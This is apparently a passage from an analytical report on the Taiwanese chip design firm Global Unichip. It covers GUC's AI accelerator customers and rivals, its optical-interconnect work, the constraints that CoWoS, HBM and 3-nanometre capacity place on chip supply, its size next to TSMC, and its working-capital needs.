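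Alchip, a Taiwanese design-service company like GUC, has confirmed that a 3-nanometre AI accelerator for a North American customer entered mass production in May 2026. The newspaper Liberty Times identifies the chip as Amazon's Trainium 3. The timing supports this, since TrendForce expected Trainium 3 production to start rising that quarter.

GUC has no comparable accelerator on record. Its work on VSORA's Jotunn8 is confirmed, but VSORA is a far smaller customer than Google or Amazon, and GUC's reported work for Google and Meta is mainly on CPUs. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in November that MediaTek, Broadcom and Marvell were competing for AI ASIC business through 2028 and beyond, and did not list GUC among the main contenders. GUC may still gain because cloud companies, according to DIGITIMES (2026), are moving from a single design partner to several for their custom chips.

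### Talk of an alliance with MediaTek

In June 2026 there were rumours that GUC might form an alliance with MediaTek, one of these competitors. According to the headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電資本布局策略受矚 傳聯發科擬結盟創意再拚ASIC* (2026), MediaTek was reportedly planning the alliance to expand in ASICs. Chen (2026) covered the rumour in English in *MediaTek-Global Unichip tie-up talk puts TSMC's AI ASIC ecosystem on watch*. Such a deal would interest TSMC, which owns about a third of GUC. Neither MediaTek nor GUC is known to have confirmed or denied the rumour.

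DIGITIMES had reported no deal in its coverage of GUC by mid-October. In August it described MediaTek, GUC and Alchip as competing to raise money for ASIC projects. MediaTek has also found a different partner in Nvidia, which agreed to buy US$3.5 billion of bonds that can convert into MediaTek shares, according to 信報財經新聞's *輝達向聯發科投資273億 強化AI硬件產業鏈* (2026). As part of the agreement, MediaTek will adopt NVLink Fusion and NVHBM. This makes GUC a less obvious partner, since NVHBM competes with GUC's memory interfaces.

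### The optical computing system

GUC is also working on ways to connect accelerators with light. Electrical signals fade quickly in copper at high speeds, which limits how much data a processor can send to other processors in a large cluster. Co-packaged optics places a small optical engine inside the processor's package, where it converts electrical signals into light and sends them out through glass fibre.

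GUC's partner for these engines is the American company Ayar Labs. Anue reporter 魏 describes a joint package design in which data leaves the main AI die over a 64 Gbps UCIe link, crosses a silicon bridge to a second die that handles input and output, and continues over another 64 Gbps UCIe link to the optical engine. The companies say the package could send and receive more than 100 Tbps at the same time, over ten times what electrical connections provide. GUC has not yet proven its own 64 Gbps UCIe circuit on silicon, so a product that depends on it is probably some way off.

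In May 2026, GUC (2026) announced a technical collaboration in which Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company that builds servers for cloud providers, contributes liquid cooling and the design of complete server racks to the effort. On October 14, Wiwynn unveiled an optical computing system with GUC and Ayar Labs, and the three companies planned what they called its first live demonstration. The announcements describe the system as a technology demonstration and mention no customer order.

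According to its 2025 business report, GUC planned to tape out a chip for an unnamed customer in the second half of 2026. The chip would use TSMC's co-packaged optics, with 3-nanometre electronic circuits and 65-nanometre optical ones.

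## How much can GUC add to the supply of AI chips?

Most data-centre accelerators need three scarce inputs: dies made on an advanced process, CoWoS packaging and HBM. GUC makes none of them. TSMC produces the wafers and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make the memory. GUC can help a customer design a better chip or reach production sooner, but it can't deliver more chips than its suppliers have the capacity to make.

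### Which input is scarcest?

Four companies used most of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025. The estimates below come from *AI Chip Components*, a dataset by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

| User | Share of CoWoS, 2025 | Share of HBM by value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% |
| Everyone else, plus unused supply | 13% | 10% |

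The figures are rounded. Amazon's CoWoS share is the four companies' total minus the other three companies' shares. Google's and Amazon's shares cover their own accelerators, whichever company helped design them. An accelerator that GUC made for any other customer, such as VSORA, belongs in the last row.

The same four companies used only about 10% of the wafers made on 5-nanometre, 3-nanometre and similar processes. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined used for AI.

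Packaging was the scarcest input in the first quarter of 2025, when the four companies used 99% of CoWoS capacity. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 by the end of 2025, and the four companies' share fell to 84%. Meanwhile, HBM became scarcer. The four companies used roughly two-thirds of it in 2024 and 97% in the fourth quarter of 2025, partly because each new Nvidia chip carried far more memory than the one before.

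Advanced wafers became harder to get in 2026. In March, Commercial Times reported that ASIC companies said 3-nanometre capacity, including wafers and packaging, was fully booked through the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *CSPs Accelerate ASIC Push in 2H26* (2026). In July, the Taiwanese broker KGI described packaging and testing capacity as tight in *AI 需求持續上修，半導體 6 月營收增幅優於歷史平均* (2026). By November, a deputy general manager at MediaTek was calling CoWoS a headache and packaging capacity the top priority, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged MediaTek* (2026).

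TSMC's chief executive had already said repeatedly that CoWoS was "sold out through 2025 and into 2026", as Epoch AI notes. The 2026 statements come mostly from companies competing for TSMC's capacity, so they provide little evidence about memory. Epoch AI's estimates end in 2025, and it is unclear from later reports which of the three inputs is now scarcest.

### Does a custom chip add computing?

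If TSMC's factories are full, making a wafer for a GUC customer leaves one fewer for Nvidia or another designer. GUC's own customers also compete for capacity. According to press reports about Tesla's AI5, GUC gives its limited 3-nanometre capacity to Microsoft and Google first. When capacity is full, a custom chip increases total computing only if it does more useful work with the same capacity than the chip it displaces.

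The following numbers are invented. A general-purpose accelerator (GPU) does 100 units of work, and a custom chip of the same size does 80 but needs less memory and power.

| | GPU | Custom chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per packaging wafer | 15 | 15 |
| HBM stacks per chip | 8 | 6 |
| Power per chip | 1 kW | 0.6 kW |
| Work per packaging wafer | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Work per HBM stack | 12.5 | 13.3 |
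| Work per kW | 100 | 133 |

Suppose packaging limits chip supply and TSMC can process 100 packaging wafers. If all of them carry GPUs, the total is 150,000 units of work. Giving 20 wafers to the custom chip lowers the total to 144,000.

Now suppose there is spare packaging capacity but only 12,000 HBM stacks, enough for 1,500 GPUs, which again do 150,000 units of work. If 2,400 of the stacks go into custom chips instead, the total rises to 152,000, even though each custom chip is slower than a GPU.

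The useful work a chip does also depends on its software. A chip that runs its models poorly uses as much wafer, packaging and memory as one that runs them well. TrendForce's *Top Eight CSPs' CapEx to Surpass $710B in 2026* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who expected that problems in tuning hardware and software together would hold back shipments of Meta's own accelerator, MTIA.

The server CPUs that GUC reportedly works on for Google and Meta compete with accelerators for 3-nanometre wafers, but not usually for HBM. KGI estimates that CPUs handle more than 40% of the workload when AI agents run. If accelerators are idle because the CPUs can't keep up, adding CPUs lets a data centre get more computing from the accelerators it already has.

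### Other ways custom chips could help

GUC told its shareholders that custom chips (ASICs) are far more energy-efficient than GPUs at running trained models, though it gave no figures. In the invented example, a site with 100 megawatts for its chips could run 100,000 GPUs or about 167,000 custom chips. The custom chips would do a third more work but need two-thirds more packaging, so the power saving adds computing only where electricity is scarcer than chips.

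Cloud companies also want to depend less on Nvidia and AMD, TrendForce reports. A second source of chips helps them negotiate prices and gives them some protection if one supplier runs late. They still depend on TSMC and the memory makers, though, and a second source doesn't by itself increase the supply of wafers.

Capacity can grow over several years, though. Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. In June 2026 SK Hynix's board approved a share issue of up to US$29.4 billion to pay for new facilities (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix eyes record US$29.4 billion Nasdaq ADR to fund AI*). Firm orders for custom chips can help justify such spending, since a manufacturer with several large customers takes less risk than one that depends on Nvidia alone.

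Google's orders are large enough to affect the supply of AI chips. The technology news site TechSpot reports that Google aims to make 5 million TPUs in 2027 and 7 million in 2028, and that Broadcom and MediaTek have increased their wafer orders at TSMC to meet those targets. GUC's orders are much smaller, and even Google's add capacity only to the extent that TSMC would have built less without them. Nvidia might well have bought the same capacity if Google hadn't.

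### How large is GUC next to TSMC?

In the fourth quarter of 2025, GUC's chip sales were equal to about 1% of TSMC's wafer revenue. Epoch AI gives TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue for that quarter as US$8.01 billion, which was 28% of its wafer revenue, so the total was about US$28.6 billion. GUC's total sales were NT$12.4 billion. If turnkey chip sales made up three-quarters of that, as they did over the full year, they came to NT$9.3 billion, or about US$290 million at NT$32.5 to the dollar.

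GUC has grown since then. Its turnkey revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about NT$16.7 billion, or US$510 million, which would be 1.8% of TSMC's wafer revenue if TSMC hadn't grown. But TSMC's revenue in June 2026 was 67.9% higher than a year earlier, according to KGI, so the actual ratio was lower.

GUC is relatively larger in 3-nanometre chips. Its sales of them were NT$22.6 billion, or about US$700 million, in the first nine months of 2026. That would equal 2.9% of TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue if TSMC's revenue had stayed at its late-2025 level. At Epoch AI's central estimate of US$20,000 per wafer, US$700 million would buy about 35,000 wafers, while TSMC would have shipped about 1.2 million over the same period.

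These ratios are only a rough guide to GUC's share of TSMC's output. They overstate it because GUC's chip sales include packaging, testing and its own profit, whereas TSMC's wafer revenue covers only the wafers. They can also understate it, because GUC buys wafers before it sells the chips. Its inventories grew by NT$7.4 billion in 2025, equal to 29% of that year's turnkey revenue, so it may have bought considerably more from TSMC than its sales suggest. Turnkey revenue also excludes chips that GUC helped design but the customer bought directly from TSMC, so the ratios don't measure GUC's influence as a designer. The share of TSMC's wafers that GUC buys could therefore be higher or lower than the ratios, but it is probably still only a few per cent.

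AI accelerators are only part of GUC's output, since its cloud sales also include CPUs and cryptocurrency chips. In August 2026, an American broker quoted in *創意獲外資點名手握3大CSP訂單 飆漲停刷6125元新天價* (高, 2026) said that GUC was working on Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator and Cobalt 200 CPU, and expected Microsoft to bring GUC at least US$250 million in 2027. Even if that US$250 million were all for accelerators, it would equal only about 0.2% of TSMC's wafer revenue at the late-2025 rate. The same article cites supply-chain talk that GUC might win a Meta accelerator project, possibly called MTIA 600, with a tape-out in the first half of 2027 at the earliest.

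Custom chips (ASICs) as a whole are a much larger business. TrendForce forecasts that ASIC-based servers will make up 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. The chip industry association SEMI repeated the 2026 figure in August and forecast that total AI server shipments would rise more than 28%. The ASIC percentages are shares of servers, which vary greatly in the number and speed of their chips, so they don't measure ASICs' share of computing power.

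Google and Amazon account for much of the ASIC total. TrendForce expects TPUs to run nearly 78% of the AI servers shipped to Google in 2026, and GPUs to run nearly 60% of Amazon's new AI servers and over 80% of Meta's. Broadcom and MediaTek are the main design partners linked to the TPU, and Alchip is linked to Amazon's Trainium 3, so the ASIC share can grow without bringing GUC much work.

### Does TSMC's stake give GUC better access to capacity?

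Investors expect GUC to get more wafers. In August 2026 its shares rose by the daily limit to a record NT$6,125 after the American broker quoted by 高 predicted that GUC would get more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027. The broker cited growing Google orders and possible work for Microsoft and Meta, but not TSMC's shareholding in GUC.

GUC's 3-nanometre revenue rose almost sevenfold in a year when 3-nanometre capacity was reportedly full, so it clearly obtained many wafers. But its customers may have secured them, because a cloud company that spends billions of dollars on chips can negotiate directly with TSMC, whichever company does the physical design.

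Alchip, a rival outside the TSMC group, also obtained 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 for its large North American customer. TSMC's partner pages for GUC and Alchip (*Alchip Technologies, Ltd*) place the two companies in the same formal category. Alchip advertises its capacity planning with TSMC in SemiWiki's *Cloud giants' shift to ASICs for cost/performance efficiency*. At an earlier investor briefing covered by 魏, Alchip's general manager said that close cooperation with TSMC should keep CoWoS capacity coming. These are sales claims, but they describe much the same advantage that investors see in GUC.

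TSMC also has little financial reason to favour GUC over a larger customer. Its 34.8% share of GUC's 2025 net profit was worth about US$40 million, compared with the US$28.6 billion of wafers it sold in a single quarter. KGI named Nvidia, Broadcom and MediaTek as the customers whose use of CoWoS would grow most in 2027.

Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2025 earnings summary* lists "new long-term supply agreements" among the highlights of the following quarter, which could mean that GUC has reserved capacity. The summary doesn't identify the other parties, which could be GUC's suppliers or customers. Four TSMC representatives on GUC's board may well make planning easier, but there is no public evidence that TSMC has given GUC wafers that it refused to a comparable company.

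### Paying for chips before selling them

GUC needs cash as well as capacity to sell finished chips, because it pays for wafers well before its customers pay for the chips. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its wafer is completed, and the customer may pay even later.

Suppose GUC spends NT$4 billion a month on production and gets the money back three months later. It then always has NT$12 billion tied up. If orders double, it has to find another NT$12 billion before the additional chips bring in any cash.

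GUC held NT$7.3 billion in advance payments from customers at the end of 2025, down from NT$9.3 billion a year earlier, even though its inventories had more than tripled. The pressure on its cash eased in the first half of 2026, when its operations generated NT$5.2 billion, compared with an outflow of NT$0.2 billion a year earlier, according to Quartr. By the end of June GUC had NT$10.0 billion in cash, or about US$310 million.

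GUC's rivals have been raising larger sums. DIGITIMES linked the race for funds among MediaTek, GUC and Alchip to a boom in custom-chip production due to start late in 2026. In August, Nvidia agreed to buy about 90% of the bonds in a US$3.9 billion sale by MediaTek, Liu (2026) reported for DIGITIMES. MediaTek called the sale the largest overseas issue of its kind by a Taiwanese company.

In June, Alchip raised US$510 million by selling 4 million new shares to international investors, who ordered ten times as many as were on offer (Alchip, 2026). Alchip said the money would mainly support growth, including the development of advanced technology. In its May resolution, the board had given a more specific purpose, buying materials in foreign currency, according to Washinmura's *3661 Alchip* (2026). GUC's fundraising plans are less clear.

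GUC may need more cash in 2027. According to a November headline on the trade site Design & Reuse, wafer prices may rise by up to 20% and some TSMC customers may have to pay in advance. If GUC were one of them, it would have to collect larger deposits from its own customers or raise more money. Otherwise it could lose orders to a better-funded rival, even if TSMC made the same number of wafers.
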